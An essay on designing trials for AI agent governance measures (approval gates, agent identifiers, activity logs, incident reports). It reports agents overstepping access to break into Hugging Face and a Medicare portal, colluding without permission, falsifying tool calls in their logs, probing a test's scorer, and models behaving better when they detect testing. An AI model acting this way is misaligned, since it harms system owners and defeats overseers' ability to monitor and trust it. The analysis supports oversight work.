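Recruiting more users helps more than observing the same users for longer. If the correlation between one user's tasks is 0.02, those tasks can never provide more information than 50 independent tasks, however many there are. Randomising each task separately, so that the same user sometimes meets the gate and sometimes doesn't, removes most of this problem. But a user who has met the gate ten times may read every purchase more carefully, even when there is no gate, which would make the gate look less useful than it is.

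A developer with a million active users could collect 280,000 tasks quickly, but a university or a small deployer could not, and would also struggle to find out which tasks ended in harm. Tabassi and colleagues note that the cost of evaluation already limits who can do it, and that grants alone are unlikely to sustain independent evaluators.

Small pilots with perfect records often create false confidence. By the arithmetic used for the audit's 60 clean runs, 3,000 tasks without harm are still consistent with a true harm rate of about 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. An agent with no safeguards and a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would complete 3,000 tasks without harm about 5% of the time. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026), which tested limits on agents that repair cloud services, observed no harm from the restricted agents when the researchers injected faults into running systems. The researchers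 rightly reported wide intervals around those zeros because they had run few trials.

### Near misses, seeded faults and other substitutes

Because harm is rare, researchers look for more common events to count, such as near misses. A near miss is an event that would have caused harm if nothing had intervened. For example, an agent booking a trip picks the wrong date, but the traveller notices before paying. If near misses are ten times as common as harm and the measure halves both, a trial that counts near misses needs a tenth as many tasks as one that counts harm.

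An approval gate, however, can turn harm into near misses. If the traveller catches a wrong date at the gate, the trial records a near miss, but without the gate the same mistake would have led to a purchase. The arm with the better outcome could therefore easily have more near misses. Researchers can avoid this problem by counting the agent's mistakes in both arms before any approval step, then measuring what share of them end in harm.

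A seeded fault is an error that researchers plant on purpose. They might alter the hotel dates in a purchase summary, see whether the traveller approves it, and cancel the order before any payment goes through. This takes far less time than waiting for natural errors. If travellers catch half of the seeded faults with the old approval screen and three quarters with a new one, fewer than 60 faults per screen are enough to detect the improvement.

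Simulated incidents allow an even faster comparison. *Rebooting Microreboot* ran 100 for each set-up and found that restrictions and checks cut the share of harmful actions from 77% to 4%. But the researchers generated the incidents and used a model of the service to estimate harm, so neither figure is a forecast for a real data centre.

Planted faults mislead when they differ from natural ones. Suppose travellers catch 90% of bookings to the wrong city but only 20% of bookings with the wrong refund conditions. A test that plants only wrong cities will make the gate look very effective, even if most of the money lost in practice goes on non-refundable fares. Researchers should therefore plant faults in the proportions in which past incidents occurred, weighted by cost. The frequency of planted faults also matters, because people who meet a planted error in every tenth purchase may stay more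 alert than people who meet a real one in every thousandth.

Other substitutes are less directly connected to harm, such as the share of actions that reach the log or the number of seconds a user spends on the approval screen. In Chupilkin's markets, random bargaining produced prices closest to the competitive level but also wasted the most gains from trade, because many mutually profitable deals never happened. A researcher who looked only at prices would have judged that market the best. A substitute is a good guide to harm only if measures that improve it have also reduced harm in earlier trials. There are very few such trials for AI agents, so a study that uses a substitute should also collect whatever data it can on actual harm.

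### Graders, benchmarks and models that change

A trial with hundreds of thousands of tasks needs software, often another language model, to decide which ones went wrong. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 (47%) gave no statistic for how far their graders agree beyond chance. Caban chose the papers to illustrate different failures, so that share isn't an estimate for the whole field. The paper also reports an experiment that compared graders with human judges on such a statistic, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Two humans agreed with each other at 0.835. A single language model agreed with humans at 0.567, a panel of three at 0.432, and a text-matching program at 0.049.

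Grading errors are especially damaging when harm is rare. Suppose an automated grader catches 90% of real harms and wrongly flags 1% of harmless tasks. If 1 in 1,000 tasks causes harm, the grader raises about 11 false alarms for every real harm it finds. With true rates of 0.10% and 0.05% in the two arms, the observed rates would be 1.09% and 1.04%, and the trial would need more than 800,000 tasks per arm to detect the difference. People can fix this with fairly little work by checking the flagged tasks by hand, without knowing which arm they came from. In a trial with 47,000 tasks per arm, the grader would flag about 500 in each.

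Benchmarks also have faults. Caban cites a review of ten popular agent benchmarks that found flawed tasks in seven of them, including a set of airline bookings in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks. A tester who used that set to measure a safeguard's side effects would badly underestimate them, since an agent that the safeguard stopped from doing anything would still score 38%. In some tests a language model plays the user, and replacing one such model with another changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. An approval gate depends on what the user does, so a simulated user is a particularly poor way to test it.

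Caban argues that these errors multiply. If a test keeps 70% of its validity when researchers generate the tasks, 80% when they simulate the users and 75% when they grade the results, it retains at most 42%. He presents this as a conceptual bound, not a theorem, and he couldn't calculate it for any of the five benchmark set-ups he examined because nobody had measured the grading step in a form he could use. Comparing two arms on the same benchmark removes some errors that affect both equally, but it doesn't help with errors that affect one arm more, such as when the grader mistakes a governed agent's polite refusals for completed work.

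For some measures, there are hardly any benchmarks to use. An analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions, which Caban also cites, sorted them by the capabilities that matter under the EU's AI Act. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6% concerned the tendency to make things up, and none concerned evading human oversight. Casper and Mindermann cite separate experiments on shutdown resistance and self-replication, but a developer who wants to know whether a stop control would work against an agent that resists it can't simply pick a standard test.

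A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better. Casper and Mindermann report that when Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, evaluated Claude 4.6, the model's output mentioned being tested so often that Apollo said its results could not give reliable evidence of alignment. In a trial that compares an agent with and without a governance measure, this can bias the result either way. If the agent detects the test and behaves well in both conditions, a useful measure will appear to have no effect. If the measure is a page of rules in the agent's instructions, the rules themselves may reveal the test, and the agent may behave better with them only because it is being tested. Testers can remove obvious signs of a test, such as a hotel called "Test Hotel", and compare behaviour in the test with logs from real use.

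Findings can also stop holding when the model changes. *When Agent Governance Helps* found that a written procedure raised success on insurance approvals from 24% to 40% with Claude Opus 4.8 but had almost no effect on some other leading models. A later test of the paper's best-performing set-up on the newer Opus 5 gave results close to those for Opus 4.8, so findings sometimes hold after an upgrade. In *RAIL Guard*, even the ranking of two measures changed with the model. Checks before each action did better than text checks overall, but with Claude Sonnet 4.6 they left 6.8% of tool calls unsafe, compared with 2.4% for text checks.

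Repeating a full field trial for every new model is impractical, because the model would be obsolete before the trial ended. It is more realistic to run one large trial, along with a bench test of the same measure on the same model. When the model changes, the developer repeats only the bench test, and a new field trial is needed if the bench result changes by more than a limit set in advance. Measures outside the model, such as a bank's card limit, should need fewer repeats.

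### What to settle before a trial starts

Researchers who choose their outcome after seeing the data can nearly always find one that improved. A trial plan should therefore be public before the first task runs. The plan can include everything Casper and Mindermann say an evaluation report ought to document, including the system's version, its environment, the task, the success criteria, and the assumptions that link the observed behaviour to real risk.

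The plan for a trial of an approval gate on travel purchases might define harm as a purchase that departs from the traveller's request and costs more than $50 after any refund within 30 days. It would state who takes part, whether the trial randomizes users or individual tasks, how many tasks it will include, and who checks the grader. It would also set a rule for stopping early if one arm is clearly doing worse. Withholding the gate from half the users is easiest to justify when the product has no gate today. If the product already has one, researchers could compare it with an improved version.

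The plan should also say what action will follow each possible result. The thresholds below are illustrative, and a payment company and a hospital would choose different ones.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Harm is lower, the 95% interval excludes no effect, and task success falls by less than 2 percentage points | Adopt the gate |
| Harm is lower and the interval excludes no effect, but task success falls by 2 points or more | Revise the gate and test it again |
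| The interval includes no effect and rules out a halving of harm | Abandon the gate, unless fidelity was so low that the trial hardly tested it |
| The interval includes both no effect and a halving | Treat the gate as unproven, and extend the trial only if the plan allowed for it |

The condition in the last row matters because researchers who keep adding tasks until the result becomes significant will eventually find an effect even if the measure has none.

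Companies and governments are most likely to resist the third row, because by then somebody will have built the gate, announced it and perhaps written it into law. A developer that runs its own trial has a stake in the result, so an outside group should hold the data or at least repeat the analysis.

Even a successful trial of this size gives only a rough estimate. If the gate really halves harm, 140,000 tasks per arm would typically produce an estimate of a 50% fall, with an interval from about 18% to 70%. That is precise enough to decide whether to keep the gate, but not for an insurer to decide how much to reduce the premium.

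## Agent identifiers and disclosure

The term "agent identification" covers several different arrangements, and a trial of one would reveal little about the others. An airline that receives a request from a travel agent may want to know whether an AI sent it, which running instance of the agent sent it, whether the traveller allowed the agent to book, and whom to call if the booking goes wrong.

| Arrangement | What the airline learns | What it still doesn't know |
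|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | It is dealing with an AI, not a person | Which AI, and whose |
| Identifier for one agent instance | This is the same running agent that sent 40 broken requests last night | Whether anyone authorised the booking |
| Credential proving authority | The traveller allowed this agent to book | Whether the agent is booking what she asked for |
| Public registry | Which company runs the agent, how to verify its requests and whom to contact | Whether this request really comes from that company |

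The identification strings that some bots send to websites don't fit neatly into any row. Each string names a product, so every running instance of that product sends the same one. Anyone can also copy the string.

### The original proposal

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed identifiers for individual instances of AI systems. An instance is roughly one user's session with a system, including the session's history. They chose instances because two sessions of the same product can behave differently, for example if an attacker has hijacked one. They modeled the identifiers on aircraft tail numbers, which can be used to look up a particular plane's maintenance and incident history.

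An ID in their scheme has two parts. The identifier is a unique string, such as a code for the system followed by a code for the instance. The attributes are any other information that might help someone decide how to deal with the agent. They tentatively suggest three: a system card (the developer's description of the system and its tests), a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created this agent or that it created.

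In one of their scenarios, a shopping agent malfunctions and starts spamming discussion forums and overloading websites. Each site can block the agent, but none can see that it is also causing trouble elsewhere. If the agent shows every site the same ID, the deployer receives several complaints about one instance and can shut it down. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) also lists detecting incidents that span several platforms as one of the main uses of IDs.

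Chan and colleagues make more modest claims about some of the other benefits. In a scenario about scam phone calls, they note that the police could often trace the caller through internet addresses instead. They conclude that IDs might save investigators time without letting them do anything they couldn't do otherwise. A trial should therefore measure how much faster or more often investigators trace an agent with an ID than one without, not just whether they can.

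An ID is useful only if the airline can verify it. The paper describes three attacks: altering an ID on its way to the airline, inventing one in someone else's name, and attaching a genuine ID to a different agent. Encryption and digital signatures already exist to counter these. But the airline must also trust whoever issued the ID, an issue the paper leaves aside. The information in an ID can also be out of date. For example, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's system card.

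The paper recommended limited experiments in settings where agents can do a lot of damage, such as large payments and contact with strangers. It also recommended that sites continue to serve agents without IDs, perhaps with a cap on the number of requests.

### How a website checks a signed request

Request signing has since reached at least one widely used product. According to Staufer and colleagues, ChatGPT Agent signs its requests with a method called HTTP Message Signatures, which works as follows:

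1. The developer creates two matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address that anyone can read.
2. When the agent requests a page from the airline, the developer's software takes selected parts of the request, such as the airline's web address and the time, and computes a signature from them with the private key.
3. The software sends the request together with the signature and a pointer to the public key.
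4. The airline's server fetches the public key and checks the signature against the parts of the request that it covers. The check fails if someone altered those parts on the way or signed with a different key.
5. The server then applies the airline's own rule, which might be to serve the page, limit the number of requests or ask for a login.

A signature can carry an expiry time, so that someone who intercepts a signed request can't keep reusing it.

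The signature method is a published standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes the internet's technical standards. Its use by bots and agents is less settled. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for letting websites set terms of access for agents, cites two IETF drafts, one for signing automated traffic and the other for a registry of signing agents. Cloudflare has also taken up the idea, and *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) cites its August 2025 post about recognising agent traffic cryptographically.

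It is harder to establish how widely agents use signatures. The AI Agent Index found that one product in 30 signs its requests, but a single popular product could account for much of the agent traffic. The share of agent requests that arrive with a valid signature would be a more useful measure. Cloudflare could count these requests on the websites it protects, along with those whose signatures fail verification.

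### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature on a request from ChatGPT Agent shows that the request came from software that holds OpenAI's key, but not that the agent is safe. If hidden text on a hotel's web page hijacks the agent, its requests will still carry valid signatures.

A valid signature also doesn't show that the agent is following its instructions. A signed request for a ticket to London is valid even if the traveller asked for Lisbon. A credential proving the agent's authority can help catch this mistake if it is specific enough, such as one that permits a single flight to Lisbon for under $900. A credential that only permits the agent to "book travel" wouldn't. Speakers at an industry conference in October 2026 were still working on this problem. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that the identity company iProov was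 particularly concerned about agents that hold a valid login but whose specific intent nobody has verified.

Companies are starting to build such credentials. Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability* describes x401, a protocol from the company Proof. Online services can use it to request proof of who authorised an agent's actions. Proof says it has a live implementation, which makes x401 at least a working prototype, but the announcement contains no evidence about its effect on fraud or mistaken purchases.

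Many users bypass agent identifiers by giving the agent their own password. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this a common pattern and warns that businesses may then struggle to distinguish the agent from the person. Developers often take a similar shortcut by giving an agent a long-lived API key, a string of characters that opens a service to whoever presents it. Such keys don't prove identity, and people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. NIST recommends giving each agent separate credentials tied to the user or system that operates it, and adds that the secure method will also have to be the easy one for consumers.

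### Official work in the United States, China and Estonia

NIST launched its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* in February 2026 to support voluntary standards, open protocols and research, including on how agents can prove their identity. Its public description includes no target for reducing harm.

The more concrete work is at NIST's cybersecurity centre. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked for comments on a possible demonstration of existing identity standards applied to agents. They planned to start with agents inside companies, where the owner controls both the agent and the systems it uses, and explicitly excluded external agents from untrusted sources. That made the project easier to run, but it left out the airline's problem of how to deal with a stranger's agent.

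The centre received more than 600 responses and has since added consumer uses. The OpenID Foundation (2026), an industry body for login standards, responded to a separate NIST request for information about the security of AI agents. It described a mismatch between the fine-grained results that agent systems expect from identity infrastructure and what organisations have put in place. In October 2026 NIST published ten principles in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them: every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with minimal and revocable access and a record it can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten.

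NIST has not yet piloted any of this or run its planned demonstrations. The final product will be a practice guide based on work in the centre's laboratories. A laboratory build can show that the components fit together, and perhaps what they cost, but the centre would need to add attackers and a comparison without the identity system to show whether an airline would suffer less fraud.

China has announced its first national standard for connecting AI agents. The seven-part standard includes a unified system for managing agents' identities. Estonia plans to assign digital identities to agents. Biometric Update's brief account mentions no pilot or outcome measure for either country. Estonia would be a convenient place for a pilot, because it already gives its residents digital identities for using public services. If it introduced agent identities in a few services at a time, it could compare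 those services with the ones that didn't have them yet.

### Do identifiers help a website screen agents?

The most common argument for identifiers is that they help websites tell good agents from bad ones. An example with made-up numbers shows when this is true. Suppose 100,000 agents visit a booking site and 1% of them are malicious. Suppose also that 5% of the malicious agents and 23% of the benign ones carry an identifier. (The 23% matches the share of products in the AI Agent Index that publish stable identification strings and addresses.)

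Then 950 malicious agents and 76,230 benign agents arrive without an identifier. The chance that an unidentified agent is malicious is 950 ÷ 77,180, or about 1.2%. The site would have assumed 1% without looking, so a missing identifier is almost no evidence of anything. In general:

P(malicious | no identifier) = m(1 − a) ÷ [m(1 − a) + (1 − m)(1 − b)]

Here m is the share of agents that are malicious, and a and b are the shares of malicious and benign agents that carry identifiers. With m fixed at 1%, the results are:

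| Benign agents with an identifier | Malicious agents with an identifier | Chance that an unidentified agent is malicious | Chance that an identified agent is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 5% | 1.2% | 0.22% |
| 90% | 5% | 8.8% | 0.06% |
| 90% | 50% | 4.8% | 0.56% |
| 90% | 90% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

If the site blocked every unidentified agent when 23% of benign agents carry identifiers, it would turn away about 80 genuine customers for each malicious agent it stopped. If 90% carried them, it would still turn away about ten. Few businesses would accept even ten, so the claim that identifiers let sites keep bad agents out looks weak at any level of adoption likely soon.

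Identifiers can be useful much earlier if a site uses them to decide who skips a check. Suppose an extra check, such as an emailed code, stops every malicious agent but costs the site an average of $1 per visit in abandoned bookings and support. Each malicious agent that gets through costs $200. Without identifiers, the expected loss from an unchecked visit is $2, so the site should check everyone. With 23% adoption, the expected loss from an identified agent is only about 44 cents, so the site should let identified agents through. It saves $22,820 in checks and loses $10,000 to the 50 malicious agents that carry identifiers.

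But once identified agents can skip the check, attackers have a reason to get identifiers, and in this example that gain disappears when more than about 11% of malicious agents have one. The benefit therefore depends more on how hard it is for dishonest developers to get identifiers than on how many honest developers do.

### Amazon, Perplexity and the incentive to hide

The calculation so far is based on adoption being given, but developers decide whether to identify their agents, and some have good commercial reasons not to. Amazon's lawsuit over Perplexity's Comet browser is the clearest example. If Comet's agent identified itself in Amazon's store, Amazon could recognise and block it.

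A company in Perplexity's position can argue that its agent visits the store at a customer's request, and that the store has no more right to know which software she uses than which glasses she wears. Amazon can reply that, unlike glasses, software that logs in and buys things creates risks, such as mistaken orders that the store has to refund. I think the store has the better case on whether agents should identify themselves, but its case for blocking them is much weaker, at least where it sells a competing shopping assistant.

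A court could decide what each side is entitled to under current law, but a ruling wouldn't show whether identification reduces fraud or mistaken purchases. A win for Amazon could make identifiers less common if developers learn that stores exclude the agents they can recognise. Some developers already advertise that their agents can avoid detection. Staufer and colleagues note that BrowserUse markets its agent as able to bypass anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

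Websites can also try to recognise agents that don't cooperate. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) sent AI-based tools to decoy websites and collected their fingerprints, which are technical traces that can distinguish one visitor's software from another's. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) released a similar framework for attributing web agents, along with a test site. Fingerprinting works without anyone's consent, which helps with uncooperative agents such as Comet but raises privacy concerns. A trial of identifiers should therefore compare them with fingerprinting as well as with doing nothing.

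### How people react to disclosure

Companies also have an incentive not to tell people they are dealing with an AI agent, because disclosure can reduce sales. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from chatbots or human workers. Undisclosed chatbots sold as well as proficient workers, but disclosing the chatbot's identity before the conversation reduced purchase rates by more than 79.7%. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt and perceived it as less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

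The experiment used highly structured calls and predates modern language models, so the effect may be much larger or smaller now. Still, a company that expects a similar loss of sales won't volunteer to disclose, which is a fairly strong argument for a legal duty such as Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. Disclosing late reduced the loss of sales in the experiment, so a law that requires disclosure without specifying when would let companies wait until the customer has more or less decided.

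It is less clear whether the lost sales were a harm. If customers dislike buying from machines, fewer purchases may be the right result of disclosure. A better trial would randomly assign conversations to disclosure at the start or disclosure only when asked, then count cancellations, refunds and complaints over the following month. Researchers would also ask customers afterwards whether they had been talking to an AI, to check whether the disclosure had informed them.

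### Objections to identifiers

The most obvious objection to agent identifiers is that they can be forged. Anyone can copy an identification string, but if the identifier is signed, an attacker has to steal a key or hijack an agent that has one. People can also lend their identifiers. Chan and colleagues reply that most users would hesitate to do this because the borrower could ruin the identifier's reputation, which is more plausible for a business than for a throwaway account. They also warn that people who rely too heavily on IDs may accuse innocent users, who may lack the expertise to show that the system failed. They advise against using an ID as the only evidence in an investigation.

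Privacy is a harder problem. If a travel agent shows the same identifier to an airline, a clinic and a political forum, the three sites can combine their records, much as advertisers do with cookies. Advertisers could then target agents whose history reveals what their users like, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds that attackers could do the same. One response is to reveal each attribute only to those who need it, so that, for example, only government authorities could learn the user's name. Another is to change the identifier often.

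Changing identifiers frequently would undermine the best argument for instance identifiers, because the malfunctioning shopping agent would look like a different agent to each forum it spammed. Booth and colleagues leave open whether identity information should last for one task or be fixed. A compromise would be to show each website a different identifier and let only the deployer link them. Websites could then report problems to the deployer without being able to match their records on a user. But the deployer would still hold a database that a thief or an overreaching government could obtain.

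The last objection is that identifiers would shut out small developers and people who run agents on their own computers. If airlines accept only agents from five approved companies, everyone else has to become a customer of one of the five. Chan and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a service that automatically creates security certificates for websites. A similar service could issue agent identifiers to anyone.

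Automatic issuance would also give identifiers to fraudsters. A website certificate proves that its holder controls a domain, not that the holder is honest, and automatic agent identifiers would have the same limit. In the example above, as identifiers become easier to get, the share of malicious agents that have them rises towards the share of benign agents that do, until identifiers are useless for screening. They could still help with tracing if somebody checks who is behind them. I doubt that one identifier can be open to everyone, private and good for screening at the same time. Using easily obtained identifiers for ordinary browsing and stricter ones for large payments would limit the damage.

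### A field trial across websites

A trial should separately test whether identifiers help websites screen agents and whether they help trace the responsible party after something goes wrong. The organisers would recruit travel and retail websites, ideally through a company that already filters their traffic, and randomly assign whole sites to three groups. Assigning individual visits would be cheaper, but an attacker who failed one visit could try the same site again.

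All the sites would use the same fingerprinting tool to spot agents and would record any signatures. The first group would change nothing else. The second group would put every suspected agent through an extra check before payment. The third would do the same but exempt agents with a valid signature. If identifiers work for screening, the third group should have nearly as little fraud as the second and lose fewer genuine bookings.

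| Outcome | How the organisers would measure it |
|---|---|
| Fraud | Confirmed fraudulent bookings per 1,000 agent visits, allowing 90 days for disputed payments |
| Lost custom | Genuine bookings that agents start but don't finish, counted separately for large developers, small developers and self-run agents |
| Tracing | Share of planted bad bookings for which the site names the responsible party within two days |
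| Forgery | Share of copied strings, expired signatures and deliberately leaked test keys that the sites accept |
| Displacement | Change in fraud at similar websites outside the trial |
| Privacy | How often an analyst can link one traveller's visits to two sites from the identifiers alone |

The tracing test can be small. The organisers' own agents would make faulty bookings, some with signatures and some without, in the proportions found in ordinary traffic. If sites trace 30% of these bookings without using identifiers and 60% when using them, about 40 bookings per group would be enough to detect the difference. The organisers would need somewhat more to allow for similarity among bookings at the same site.

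Detecting a change in fraud takes a much larger trial. As calculated earlier, detecting a fall from 1% of agent visits to 0.5% would take about 4,700 visits per group if visits were independent. But fraud rates differ between websites, so visits to the same site are correlated. With a correlation of 0.01 and 10,000 visits per site, each group needs about 47 sites, or 141 in all.

The trial could also vary adoption, because a developer can sign its agent's requests to some websites and not to others. Cooperating developers could sign everything they send to a random half of the sites in each group, which would show whether identifiers start to help at 30% adoption or only at 90%. The organisers should run the trial for at least six months and count malicious agents with valid signatures every week, because attackers will need time to learn that a signature gets them past the check.

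## Activity logs and incident reports

An airline can use an agent identifier to find out whom to call about a bad booking. Whoever answers the call needs an activity log, a stored record of the agent's inputs, outputs and actions, to work out what the agent did. Their company uses an incident report to share the findings with people outside it, such as a regulator or the owner of an affected system.

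The original proposal for agents is *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), from a group led by Alan Chan, who also led the work on identifiers. It discusses logs, identifiers and real-time monitoring, which means checking an agent's actions as they happen. It outlines several versions of each measure, and the more informative versions are generally more intrusive.

Supporters of activity logs and incident reports say they let investigators reconstruct what happened, help companies detect trouble sooner, and help other companies learn how to prevent a repeat. Any of these claims could be true even if the others are false. Two incidents in 2026 were unplanned tests of these claims. In June, an OpenAI model got into an Australian government portal for health statistics, and in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

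### What a log has to contain

Suppose a travel agent books a hotel for the wrong week. To find out why, an investigator needs at least six entries.

| Entry | What the investigator can't tell without it |
|---|---|
| Instruction, including any web text the agent read | Whether the traveller gave the wrong dates or a web page changed them |
| Exact model version | Whether the fault arrived with last night's update |
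| Tool call (what the agent sent to the hotel) | Whether the agent asked for the wrong week |
| Response (what the hotel sent back) | Whether the hotel misbooked a correct request |
| Authorising person | Who approved the payment |
| Time, with the time zone | Whether the approval came before the payment |

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can design agents to produce such records automatically, an advantage over human workers. But no single company sees everything. The model developer sees the text going into and out of the model, the deployer can record the tool calls, and the hotel sees only the requests that reach it. A central archive would solve this problem, but whoever ran it would learn a great deal about everyone's business. *Visibility into AI Agents* discusses the resulting concentration of power and loss of privacy.

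An agent shouldn't be able to edit its own log. Developers can keep the log in storage that the agent can't reach, and link the entries with hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a text:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint and H is the function that computes each fingerprint. Changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint, so an outsider who holds a copy of the latest one can detect the change. The chain protects entries only after they are written, so it will also preserve any false entry that an agent gets into the log.

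Privacy is a reason to delete logs early. The survey *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) lists two ways to protect users: deleting logs after a set period and not recording inputs and outputs at all. But OpenAI found the June intrusion in Australia up to 54 days after it happened, so a 30-day deletion rule could have destroyed the evidence. Deciding how long to keep logs is harder when they contain customers' passport numbers than when they come from a company's own test runs, as these did. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the full text for a month, and the times, model versions and tool names for a year or more.

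Logs are also a security risk because they can contain passwords and details of how a system works. In another of the Australian incidents, a crime-statistics system returned its operational logs to an OpenAI model, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

### What the Hugging Face records could establish

Hugging Face at first had little evidence about the intrusion beyond the traces in its own systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company didn't know whose agents they were. Hugging Face later recovered agent logs from a code sandbox that the agents had used. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the resulting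 reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

OpenAI and Hugging Face identified the source of the incident by comparing records. According to OpenAI's August technical report, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and, in its own investigation, had found the name of an OpenAI server.

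The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

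The investigators disagree about the agents' motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agents were trying to steal the solutions to their test, and OpenAI's report describes the attack in much the same way. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly after information about how the test's automated scorer worked. Hugging Face had to infer the motive largely from the agents' actions. METR and OpenAI could both read the agents' reasoning and still described the motive differently, so even a very full log may not settle why an agent did something.

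The records had other weaknesses:

- The transcripts gave no times for individual actions. METR estimated them and checked its method against exact times for 20 actions.
- Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity. METR believes it had a bit over 90% of the activity on the agents' main message board.
- Roughly 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had deliberately falsified. The cases METR found were small and obvious experiments, but it couldn't rule out that agents had successfully deleted records elsewhere.

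OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That fits with METR's 7% figure only if those logs are separate from the transcripts METR read, or if OpenAI didn't count the small experiments.

METR also depended on OpenAI to select the records. The first set, of about 285 transcripts, came from a search for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, and METR substantially revised its report. OpenAI also chose which dates the investigation covered, and the investigation did not examine how the behaviour arose in training. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of the root cause. METR also couldn't rerun the main model, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident.

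METR used roughly $400,000 of computing credits to read the records, or about $300 per transcript. It had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. One agent missed a large amount of data, and the investigators took some time to notice.

### Alerts that nobody acted on

Logs speed up detection only if somebody reads them and acts. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation and saw that agents were using an internal system to pass messages, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. After a second alert on 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of that system. They took it offline, made fixes and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. OpenAI's report says that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't see the significance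 of the agents' communication at the time.

The agents compromised Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion that week, largely with its own AI tools. OpenAI's next alert came on 19 July, and OpenAI connected the two events a day later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having missed and failed to act on several warnings during this period.

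OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This may be true, but OpenAI improved its methods after it knew what to look for, and the June alert had also reached people in time. OpenAI now also expects staff who receive the most serious alerts to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, which deals more directly with what went wrong.

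Whether staff keep pausing runs when they receive an alert will depend on the number of false alarms. OpenAI's later review covered "billions" of runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. One false alarm per million runs would mean 1,000 false alarms per billion runs. A company could test its staff by planting harmless alerts among the real ones and counting how often they pause the run.

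### The Medicare portal and 84 days

In the Australian case, OpenAI had asked an unreleased model to research spending on medicines. The model gained non-public access to a statistics service for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It retrieved internal files and aggregate statistics, but OpenAI has found no evidence that it reached anyone's medical records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the access occurred on 18 June, that OpenAI learned of it in August, and that the company told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

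Information Age, citing emails tabled in the Australian parliament, puts the access at about 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time. The 18 June date is therefore San Francisco time, while the 10 September date is Canberra time. Measured in a single time zone, the gap was just under 83 days. Logs need to include time zones so that readers can calculate such gaps correctly.

| Stage | How long it took | What might shorten it |
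|---|---|---|
| From the access to OpenAI's internal record of it | Up to 54 days | Checking the logs sooner |
| From that record to the email to Services Australia, which runs the portal | At least 29 days | A deadline for telling those affected |
| From the email's arrival to someone reading it | About 36 hours | A direct contact instead of a public mailbox |
| From reading it to taking the portal offline | About 4 days | A report that is quicker to verify |

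Most of the delay came before OpenAI knew about the incident. Services Australia also had logs, which its staff searched after the email arrived, but nothing in the published timeline suggests they had noticed the intrusion earlier.

According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts". Yet its email was still wrong about whether the model had accessed credentials. It said OpenAI had found no evidence of this, and a briefing for the responsible minister repeated the claim on 18 September. Ten days later, in the statement that IT-Online relays, OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. A system's owner needs to know quickly if credentials have been stolen, because they work until someone changes them.

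OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for the company's handling of the response. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that it is better to inform people early, even with partial information. The Medicare case supports this view, since the first notice was unreliable even after a month of checking.

### Do reports prevent repeats?

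Hugging Face's disclosure of its break-in prompted OpenAI to review its earlier training and evaluation runs, and in August OpenAI found the Australian intrusions. Services Australia might otherwise never have learned that its systems had been broken into.

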